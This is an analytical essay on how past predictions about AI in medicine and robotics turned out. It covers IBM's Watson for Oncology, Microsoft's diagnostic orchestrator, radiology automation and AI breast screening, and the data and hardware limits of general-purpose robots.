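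IBM replied that this picture was inaccurate and out of date. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe* (Morris, 2018) reported the company's statement that 230 hospitals were using its cancer and genetics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. Watson for Oncology by then covered 13 cancers, and IBM had released 11 software updates in a year, some of which added national guidelines. Morris also noted that no patients had been harmed. The updates may well have fixed some of the errors, but the numbers of hospitals and patients do not show that the advice was good.

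IBM had not run a clinical trial, and regulators in the United States and South Korea had not required one. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, compared the product to a parachute, which nobody tests in a randomised trial because its value is obvious. The comparison is weak because most cancer patients at a good hospital already get reasonable treatment, so any benefit from the software would probably be too small to see without a trial.

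### What the agreement studies measured

Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured how often its recommendations for real patients matched those of local doctors. Doctors at a Copenhagen hospital agreed with it in about 33% of cases and dropped it, while elsewhere agreement reached 96% for some cancers. STAT found that paying customers or IBM staff had taken part in all but one of the studies.

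High agreement with doctors is weak evidence that the program improves care, because a program that is clearly worse than the doctors can have the same agreement rate as one that is clearly better. Suppose that local doctors choose the best treatment for 80 patients in 100, and that the program agrees with them on 90. The program chose the best treatment for only 70 patients if the doctors were right in all ten disagreements, but for 90 if the program was right in all ten.

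Low agreement is more informative. If the program agrees with the same doctors on only 33 patients, it can be right about at most 53, so it must be worse than they are. But this assumes that each patient has one best treatment, and for many of these patients no evidence showed which treatment that was. Leif Jensen, who directed the Copenhagen cancer centre, thought the program put too much weight on American studies. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment the program most often recommended for breast cancer. Agreement rates therefore partly measured how closely a hospital's habits and budget resembled those of Memorial Sloan Kettering.

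Watson was probably most useful in hospitals without cancer specialists. At one such hospital in Mongolia's capital, general doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Their patients gained a lot if the advice was sound, but nobody there was well placed to notice if it was wrong.

### What the failure showed in 2018

By 2018 there was good evidence that copying a few specialists' preferences, case by case, was a slow way to build a medical adviser. IBM had promised more than it could deliver. MD Anderson's experience also showed that connecting a program to a hospital's records could be as hard as building it.

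This showed little about whether computers could diagnose disease. Watson for Oncology did not make diagnoses, and its method had little in common with the neural networks that researchers were already training to read medical images. STAT's reporters did not dismiss medical AI either, and listed Google's DeepMind, which was then training AI to detect eye disease, among IBM's rivals.

Suppose a forecaster in 2018 thought that a product built and sold this way had an 80% chance of disappointing if good machine diagnosis was decades away, and a 70% chance if it was less than ten years away. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.14. If the forecaster had thought both timelines equally likely, they should have raised the chance of "decades away" from 50% to only 53% after the product disappointed.

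The size of IBM's investment is a misleading measure of how much this failure shows about the limits of AI. IBM paid $2.6 billion for Truven, a company with data on 100 million patients, but the treatment recommendations still came from a couple of dozen doctors. MD Anderson spent much of its project money on a business plan. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business, including products from Truven, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Press reports put the price at more than $1 billion, well below what IBM had paid for Truven alone.

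### Microsoft's diagnostic system

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system that does make diagnoses, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) had described an earlier version in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. They turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. A doctor or program sees two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file reveals findings only when asked, and makes up a plausible result for any test the real doctors did not order. A second model marks the final diagnosis against the published one.

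MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests and visits. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

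In 2025, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850. The standard version of MAI-DxO, which adds the panel, diagnosed 81.9% correctly at $4,735, so the panel mostly saved money. Most of the accuracy came from o3, a general-purpose language model that nobody had to teach one cancer at a time. The slow training that held back Watson for Oncology was therefore a limit of IBM's method.

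In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly. Doctors scored 36% when they could use textbooks and online references and 22% when they could not, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). In the 2025 version, doctors scored 20%, but the researchers had barred them from searching online, partly because the published answers are there. Access to references narrowed the gap in the 2026 study from 61 percentage points to 47, so the ban explained only a small part of the gap.

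The models might also have seen the published cases in training, so in 2025 the researchers set aside the 56 newest cases as a check. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the others.

The journal's editors choose cases because they puzzle doctors, which lowers the doctors' scores. The doctors in the 2025 study were also all generalists, who would normally send such patients to a specialist. On more typical emergency cases the gap was smaller, with 80% for MAI-DxO and 47% for doctors. This comparison is more useful because the cases are closer to those a hospital sees every day.

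### From simulated cases to patients

A simulated patient answers clearly in clinical language, while real patients forget, misunderstand and contradict themselves. The hard cases also included no healthy people, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often their system would find a disease that was not there. If ten in 1,000 people who visit a family doctor have a serious illness, a program that detects eight of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of the rest would flag about 58 people. About 50 of them would be well, and many of those would have tests they did not need.

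Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston compared diagnoses by an OpenAI model, o1-preview, with those of two hospital doctors on 76 real emergency cases. Two other doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model, and Fortune (2026) reported that the results favoured the AI. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, although the comparison did not cover what happened to the patients.

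Microsoft AI titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which is as ambitious as anything IBM said about Watson. But Microsoft had first tested its system, MAI-DxO, against doctors on cases with known answers, and the system could have done worse than they did. Nobody has yet shown that MAI-DxO works in routine care or that patients do better when doctors use it. Microsoft plans to test it next on patients in Beth Israel's emergency waiting rooms, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). The patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent ones. As of late October, Microsoft had not given a start date.

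## Radiology: accurate programs and a growing profession

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or by 2026 at the latest. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

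The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, later separated Hinton's prediction from his prescription. Hinton predicted that AI would read medical images without human help, which was within his expertise. His prescription, to stop training radiologists, also depended on law, hospital budgets and what radiologists' jobs involve. Nobody on stage objected, and Gans found the argument compelling at the time.

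### What happened to the jobs

The prescription was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs for them, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year. Mousa puts average pay at $520,000, which is 48% above the 2015 average, although general prices rose by about a third over the same period.

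Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than its size would suggest, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

Specialist training in radiology often takes five or six years, so doctors who began in 2016 finished around 2021 or 2022. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, they would now lack those doctors during a shortage. That would be a much greater loss than the retraining some specialists would have needed if he had been right and hospitals had ignored him.

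In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI and become more efficient. That fairly describes his prediction, but his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if their jobs are going to disappear.

### What CheXNet's score measured

It is harder to judge whether the prediction about images came true. An early sign in its favour was CheXNet, a neural network for detecting pneumonia. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues at Stanford (2017) trained it on more than 100,000 public chest X-rays and reported that it exceeded the average performance of radiologists.

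They compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 X-rays. Nobody knew for certain which of these patients had pneumonia, so the researchers marked each reader against the other four, treating each of those in turn as correct. Their measure, the F1 score, works out like this for two readers:

F1 = 2 × (images both readers flagged) ÷ (images the first flagged + images the second flagged)

If two readers each flag 100 images and agree on 43 of them, the score is 0.43. CheXNet averaged 0.435 and the radiologists 0.387, but one of the four radiologists scored 0.442.

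CheXNet therefore agreed with the radiologists slightly more than they agreed with one another. It learned from labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports, so it could do well by learning what a typical radiologist would say. The result does not show that it would miss fewer cases of pneumonia than they would. The agreement studies of Watson for Oncology had a similar weakness. Rajpurkar and colleagues also gave CheXNet and the radiologists only front-view X-rays and no patient history, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view.

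### From single findings to whole scans

Companies went on to sell hundreds of programs for reading scans. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Most look for one finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of programs, and know which one to use, to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the programs deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together make up a minority of American scans. Rare conditions get few programs because developers cannot find enough labelled examples, a shortage that also slowed driverless cars.

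Programs were also less accurate outside the hospitals where developers had trained them. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, where the equipment and record-keeping differ. Of the programs in 2024 whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave blurred and ambiguous images out of the training data, although doctors most need help with those images. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding because the staples create bright streaks in the image.

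Building programs one disease at a time was slow. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy in China had made separate programs for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, bowel and oesophagus, and each took two or three years. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) that Zhang Jianpeng, one of the researchers, wondered whether they could finish in a lifetime at that rate.

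In September 2026 the same group and a hospital in Hangzhou published a single model, *RADAR*, that checks abdominal scans for 146 conditions. They trained it on more than 400,000 scans paired with the reports doctors had already written, so nobody had to label images by hand. Earlier attempts had struggled because small abnormalities were easy to miss among so many organs. Zhang watched radiologists work through the abdomen organ by organ, and the team built the model to match each organ with the part of the report that described it.

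On 39,160 examinations the model's average AUC was 0.913, meaning it ranked a patient with a given condition above one without it about 91% of the time. At eight outside hospitals the average was only slightly lower, at about 0.895. Mousa's 20-point figure is not directly comparable because it uses different measures. Stanford's Merlin, a similar model published in March 2026, also remained accurate on more than 44,000 outside scans, according to Yee in *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*.

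The Chinese team also had 26 radiologists read scans from 300 patients. RADAR did better on average than 23 of them, and the other three were all senior. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) that 15 of the 26 were juniors. With the model's help, radiologists detected about 10% more of the disease that was present and took 30.7% less time per scan.

These models show that the one-finding limit came from the methods used, and that better methods had largely removed it by 2026. But checking for many conditions at once can produce many false alarms. If a program raised a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients on each of 146 conditions, the average healthy patient would receive about seven. At present, a radiologist has to decide which alarms to ignore.

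### Breast screening: an early failure and a large trial

Programs that did well in the laboratory have disappointed in clinics before. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later paid radiologists $7 extra per screening mammogram for using it, and by 2010 they were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in an analysis of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002, doctors at the seven clinics that had adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018.

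Doctors may have trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who used its prompts found barely half the cancers in a set of films, while a separate group without the prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that the software failed to mark, so many doctors probably took the lack of a mark as reassurance.

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested newer software. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard Swedish screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

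| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% less reading work. A 44% cut takes the average from two readings per woman to about 1.1. Some Swedish regions have already adopted the method.

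Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next screening, matter most because they include cancers the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) tested whether AI support would raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI support therefore narrowly passed the test, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

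The rates in the table imply that AI support led to about 74 more cancers being found at screening, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 63 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thought a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Higher sensitivity does not show whether the panel was right, because finding harmless cancers also raises it. Even with no fall in interval cancers, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

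MASAI is the strongest evidence in Hinton's favour, since for most women a program replaced one of two expert readers with no measurable harm. But a radiologist still read every mammogram. In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for a program to replace.

Better software may not help much with interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compares the version used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the earlier one. Several independently built systems also have nearly the same overall accuracy, and the researchers suggest that AI working alone may have reached a plateau.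 If so, the limit may lie in the mammograms, because some tumours may not have formed when the images were taken.

### General models and hard cases

General-purpose models such as GPT-5 can also read scans, and patients now upload their own. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested these models on 50 difficult cases that two experienced radiologists had picked from colleagues' submissions. Each case had one clear diagnosis that a reader could make from the images alone. Four qualified radiologists scored 83% on average, and four trainees scored 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

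Two months later the same group tested Google's newly released Gemini 3.0 Pro on the same cases. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that the model scored 51% through the ordinary web page and averaged 57% over three runs with more computing effort.

The 2026 version of the test has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A reader who gets half the cases right with full confidence scores 1,000 out of 2,000 if they answer "I don't know" to the rest, but zero if they answer the rest wrong with full confidence. Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone,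 Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

General models therefore went from well below trainees to nearly level with experts on accuracy in about a year. Their confidence is still a less reliable guide to whether they are right, which matters a great deal if nobody checks the answer. Results also depend on the choice of cases. Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes an August 2025 study in which the best general model was already on a par with expert radiologists on quiz cases from a radiology society.

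Hinton's prediction about images was wrong at five years and partly right at ten. By 2026 AI could match or beat most radiologists on many well-defined reading tasks. It had not clearly outperformed the best radiologists at reading a whole scan, and hospitals still did not let it read most scans alone. Hinton was far too confident when he called the outcome "completely obvious", but his prediction about images was much closer than his prediction about jobs.

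### Why better reading did not mean fewer radiologists

A 2012 study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as overseeing examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. A tool that cuts reading time by 30.7%, as RADAR did in its test, would save such a radiologist about 11% of the working day.

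The number of scans has grown faster than that. American radiologists' caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If their other work grew in proportion, a radiologist with RADAR's help would still be about 11% busier than in 2018. Even if AI did all the reading, the other 64% of the work would fully occupy every radiologist once the number of scans had risen by 56%.

A rise of similar size occurred when hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s. Within a year, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans, and none lost their jobs. Faster results led doctors to order more scans, and American imaging per insured patient rose 60% from 2000 to 2008. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use increases total use enough to cancel the savings.

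The 36% figure may not fit the whole profession. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. A program that could read scans alone would threaten their jobs much more than those of hospital radiologists who also perform procedures.

Law and insurance rules hinder the use of programs that read scans without a doctor. Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, and Medicare pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. The FDA asks makers of assistive tools only to match products already on sale, but a program that works without a doctor must also refuse any image it cannot handle. IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few to have met that standard. It accepts only adults not already diagnosed with such damage, and it rejects photographs of poor quality.

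Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes on its own, and one sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Gans points out that insurers have reason to be cautious, because a faulty program can repeat one mistake on thousands of patients. The maker of IDx-DR had to promise to pay clinics for damage caused by the program's errors.

### How far radiology stands for other work

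The disagreement over what holds AI back could affect whether hospitals replace radiologists. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that they could already replace many radiologists with AI if the rules allowed it. Radiologist Rishi Seth answered, in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, that today's programs cannot judge what a finding means for a particular patient, and that without a radiologist it would be unclear who was responsible for errors. Both have a financial interest in the answer, because Katz's hospitals pay radiologists and Seth works for a company that sells software to radiologists.

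Researchers who study work disagree along similar lines about other jobs. Radiology looked like the easiest expert job to automate, with its digital images and clear right answers. Gans saw radiologists as an early test of whether AI would replace workers, and takes their continued employment as good evidence that other workers are safe. Mousa also expects many skilled jobs to follow the same path, because they combine varied tasks, high stakes and demand that grows as the work gets cheaper. Mousa contrasts them with content moderation, where machines make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

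The reader who questioned the 36% figure thought that legal and payment rules explained more than the Jevons paradox did, and expected AI to affect software developers differently because they have no such protection. This is a strong objection. Hospitals could not have replaced most radiologists with software however good it was, so the survival of those jobs is weak evidence that jobs without such protection are safe from AI. The rules partly reflect doubts about the software, but they would have kept radiologists in work for some years after those doubts had gone.

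Some forecasters have counted the continued demand for radiologists among the reasons to expect general AI late, but the rules also make it weaker evidence. Suppose radiologists had a 95% chance of still being in demand in 2026 if general AI was far off and, because of the rules, an 85% chance if it was near. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.1. If hospitals had been free to buy readings that no doctor had signed, the 85% might have been 50%, and the ratio would have been 1.9.

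For most of the decade, radiologists were also competing with programs that looked for one finding at a time. Models that read a whole abdomen at close to expert level appeared in journals only in 2026, so their effect on jobs has barely begun. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that radiology shows most jobs are reasonably safe in the medium run, provided AI does not become AGI. Forecasters cannot tell from radiologists' salaries whether it will.

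## General-purpose robots: the obstacles of a physical body

A program that reads scans takes in an image and returns text. A robot also has to act through a physical body, with sensors and motors that wear out, while its surroundings keep changing. Engineers have built good robots for single jobs, such as welding car bodies, since the 1960s, but the stalled projects tried to build one robot for many jobs.

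### Four stalled projects

Rodney Brooks founded Rethink Robotics in 2008 to make factory robots that ordinary workers could teach by moving the robot's arms. He writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the company sold thousands of robots in two models, Baxter and Sawyer. Rethink closed in October 2018, short of cash after a possible buyer withdrew. The springs in Baxter's joints made it safer to stand beside but less precise, and the Danish firm Universal Robots sold factories far more of its stiffer arms. Since a rival did well in much the same market, the closure is better evidence about Rethink's product than about robots in general.

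In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. An ordinary solving program chose the moves, and a neural network controlled the fingers. OpenAI trained the network only in simulation, for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The hand succeeded in 60% of attempts when the scramble took 15 turns to undo, and in 20% when it took the maximum of 26. If every turn was equally likely to fail, the hand completed each one about 94% to 97% of the time. To solve the hardest scrambles 97% of the time, it would have needed to complete 99.9% of its turns.

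By July 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder, blamed a shortage of data and said the company could move faster in fields that had plenty. OpenAI's own work offers something close to a controlled comparison, because in mid-2020 it had released GPT-3, a language model that also relied on a large neural network and whose successors became ChatGPT. Networks with abundant text to learn from advanced quickly while the network controlling the robot hand stalled, so the hand's trouble was not a limit of neural networks in general.

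Alphabet closed Everyday Robots as a separate unit in early 2023, during company-wide cuts, though Google's research teams kept some of the staff and technology. Around 100 of the unit's one-armed, wheeled robots had been wiping tables and sorting rubbish in Google's offices. Wiping tables saves an employer little money, so Alphabet could have closed the project to cut costs even if the robots worked well.

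Tesla has repeatedly missed its targets for Optimus, its humanoid (a robot of roughly human shape), but has not closed the project. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) and Fortune (2026) recount Elon Musk's promises.

| When | What Musk announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | A thousand or more robots working in Tesla's factories in 2025 | In January 2026 he said the factories were not using them "in a material way" |
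| July 2024 | High production for other companies, he hoped, in 2026 | Tesla now expects to deliver to them around the end of 2027 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things by the end of the year | Tesla built far fewer |

According to Egypt Independent, The Information reported that Tesla's internal goal for 2025 was to build at least 5,000 Optimus robots, half the number Musk had given investors, and that Tesla later cut that goal. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* that the company was building several hundred a week in August 2026, about ten times its spring rate. Most of the robots stay inside Tesla for testing and data collection. Those in its factories work in supervised areas on tasks that engineers programmed one by one.

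### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built those skills into large parts of the human brain, where they work without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, so machines can match them more easily.

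By 1961, Heinrich Ernst, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks. The most common robot hand is still a mid-1960s design with two flat fingers that open and close. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

But the age of a skill is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for machines. Seeing and running are both ancient, yet neural networks learned to recognise objects in photographs during the 2010s, and the fastest humanoid robot in a Beijing half-marathon finished in two hours and 40 minutes in April 2025. A year later the winning robot took about 50 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance.

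Evolution gave people much of their ability to see and move, and engineers have to supply a substitute. They had millions of labelled photographs for vision and accurate simulators for running, but they have neither for using hands. Unlike Moravec's version of the paradox, this one implies that a skill could become easy for machines quite suddenly once someone finds a way to produce the data.

### The 100,000-year data gap

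Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates the shortage of robot data in a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025). He calculates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large model of language and images. The largest reported set of robot data held about one year of movement, which many people and robots working in parallel had recorded in a bit less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much data for a robot model as ChatGPT was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

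The first number for text is easy to check. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or word pieces, which is roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 238 words a minute without sleeping gets through 125 million words a year, so reading it all would take about 90,000 years.

The second number holds only if companies never speed up their data collection. If they collected one year of data in the first year and steadily more each year after that, the wait would be far shorter.

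| Amount of robot data collected each year | Years until the total passes 100,000 years' worth |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 100,000 |
| Doubles every year | 17 |
| Triples every year | 12 |
| Grows tenfold every year | 6 |

Data collection did speed up. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI reported training a model on 270,000 hours of real handling tasks, or about 31 years, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots and have them practise tasks (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). If each robot practised half the time, the fleet would need 10 to 20 years to record 100,000 years of movement.

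Goldberg also assumes that an hour of robot data is as useful for training as an hour of reading, and that a general-purpose robot needs as many hours as a chatbot. Each assumption could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. A robot folding the same towel for the thousandth time records little that is new, whereas text on the internet varies enormously. But Waymo's 271 million driverless miles were more than enough for a taxi service, and at 15 miles an hour they come to about 2,000 years of driving, a fiftieth of Goldberg's figure. Driving is one task, though, and Waymo's engineers also built in a lot of knowledge by hand.

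Goldberg expects learning from data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, and does not think it will take 100,000 years. He wants companies to get there by selling robots for narrow jobs that collect data as they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, had sorted more than 100 million packages and gathered 22 years of robot data in four years. Its machines combine neural networks with older engineering methods, such as calculating an arm's movements from geometry. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this approach, but Ambi's record shows that it works for one job.

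### Why practice is slow and simulation fails

A robot that practises a 30-second task without a break makes 2,880 attempts a day, so a million attempts would take it almost a year. Software can practise on thousands of computers at once, and much faster than real time. Adding robots also speeds up practice, but each one costs money and needs someone to reset the scene when it knocks things over.

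Simulation would remove that limit if it were accurate enough. Goldberg says it works well for flying, walking and backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Fingers and objects touch at edges and surfaces that deform slightly, and friction depends on bumps too small to see. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot that does well in simulation may therefore fail with real objects, a problem roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

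OpenAI dealt with the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulated cube's size, weight and friction during training, so that the real cube would be one more variation. The trained network could then solve a real cube some of the time. But the method takes a lot of computation, since the network needed 13,000 simulated years to learn to handle one object.

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking, but this footage lacks information that would help robots learn those tasks. A flat image does not record exactly where the fingers are in three dimensions, and Goldberg does not expect researchers to be able to recover those positions precisely in the foreseeable future. Video also does not record how hard the fingers are pressing.

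### Touch, on-board computing, breakage and falls

The skin on the gripping side of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long, although she could see normally and still feel forces in her muscles.

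A robot must also react quickly, but it can't carry the computing hardware of a data centre. A humanoid's battery typically stores around two kilowatt-hours, which one data-centre chip drawing 700 watts would use up in under three hours even if the robot stood still. Google's 2025 Gemini Robotics system partly avoided this problem by running the large network remotely and a small, fast one on the robot. That requires a good connection, and a robot carrying a patient downstairs can't stop if the signal drops. Tesla plans to address the problem with a better chip, to be fitted around April 2027.

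Robot hands also break. Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus did not wear out after a month of use. Fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects and tough enough to withstand constant wear, and unlike skin, they do not heal. Lambert reports that Musk agreed the hand was the main problem and also listed the AI as unsolved.

Large walking robots are dangerous when they fall. Doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times as heavy, and it also falls twice as far, so its fall releases about 16 times the energy. Walking humanoids use powerful motors to keep their balance, so their legs can also swing out hard as they fall. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size one. He has kept away from walking Digits, humanoids made by Agility Robotics, since one fell while he was standing too close. A commenter speaking for Agility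 replied under his essay that factories normally fence off robots from workers anyway, and called a 24-month plan to make Digit safe outside its fence "conservative".

### Can robots learn dexterity by watching?

In the summer and autumn of 2025 Tesla and Figure, an American humanoid maker, said they would teach their robots mainly from video of people working. Brooks thought this was bound to fail. He argued that neural networks had succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. They split sound into frequency bands, gave image networks a structure copied from the visual system of cats and monkeys, and cut text into word pieces. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

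The argument from the three successes is weaker than it looks. Since 2020, image networks without the structure borrowed from animals have matched those that have it when trained on more data. Built-in structure seems to reduce the amount of data needed rather than make learning possible. But needing less data matters a great deal for robots, so Brooks may be right about the next decade for a slightly different reason.

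Readers of the essay raised a better objection. Many experts had said that a machine could never master language from text alone, since words refer to things it had never seen or felt, but language models did, which Brooks admits surprised him. Another reader pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she could not reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel, as factory workers do all day. Johansson's volunteer had relied on touch all her life, whereas a machine that never had it might learn other ways of lighting a match. In some tasks, though, the camera cannot see the object at all.

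Besides using video, companies betting on learning pool data from many kinds of robots and tasks, and start from a model already trained on images and language, so each new skill needs less practice. In 2023 Google DeepMind and a group of university laboratories combined over a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot. A model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the models the laboratories had built for their own robots. If skills transfer like this, a general-purpose robot may need far less than 100,000 years of data.

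Robots succeed less often in unfamiliar places. Google's RT-1, trained in 2022 on 130,000 demonstrations with Everyday Robots machines, carried out 97% of the instructions it had practised, but only 59% when the kitchen and background changed. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco start-up, showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. Only about 400 hours of the robot's training data came from mobile robots doing housework. The company said the robot still made many mistakes.

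An outside contest at the end of 2025 tested teams on 50 simulated household tasks. The winning team, which had adapted a Physical Intelligence model, scored 26%, counting partial credit. In Figure's longest factory trial, its robots loaded over 90,000 metal parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW plant. They did one task in one place, so the trial is better evidence of endurance than of adaptability.

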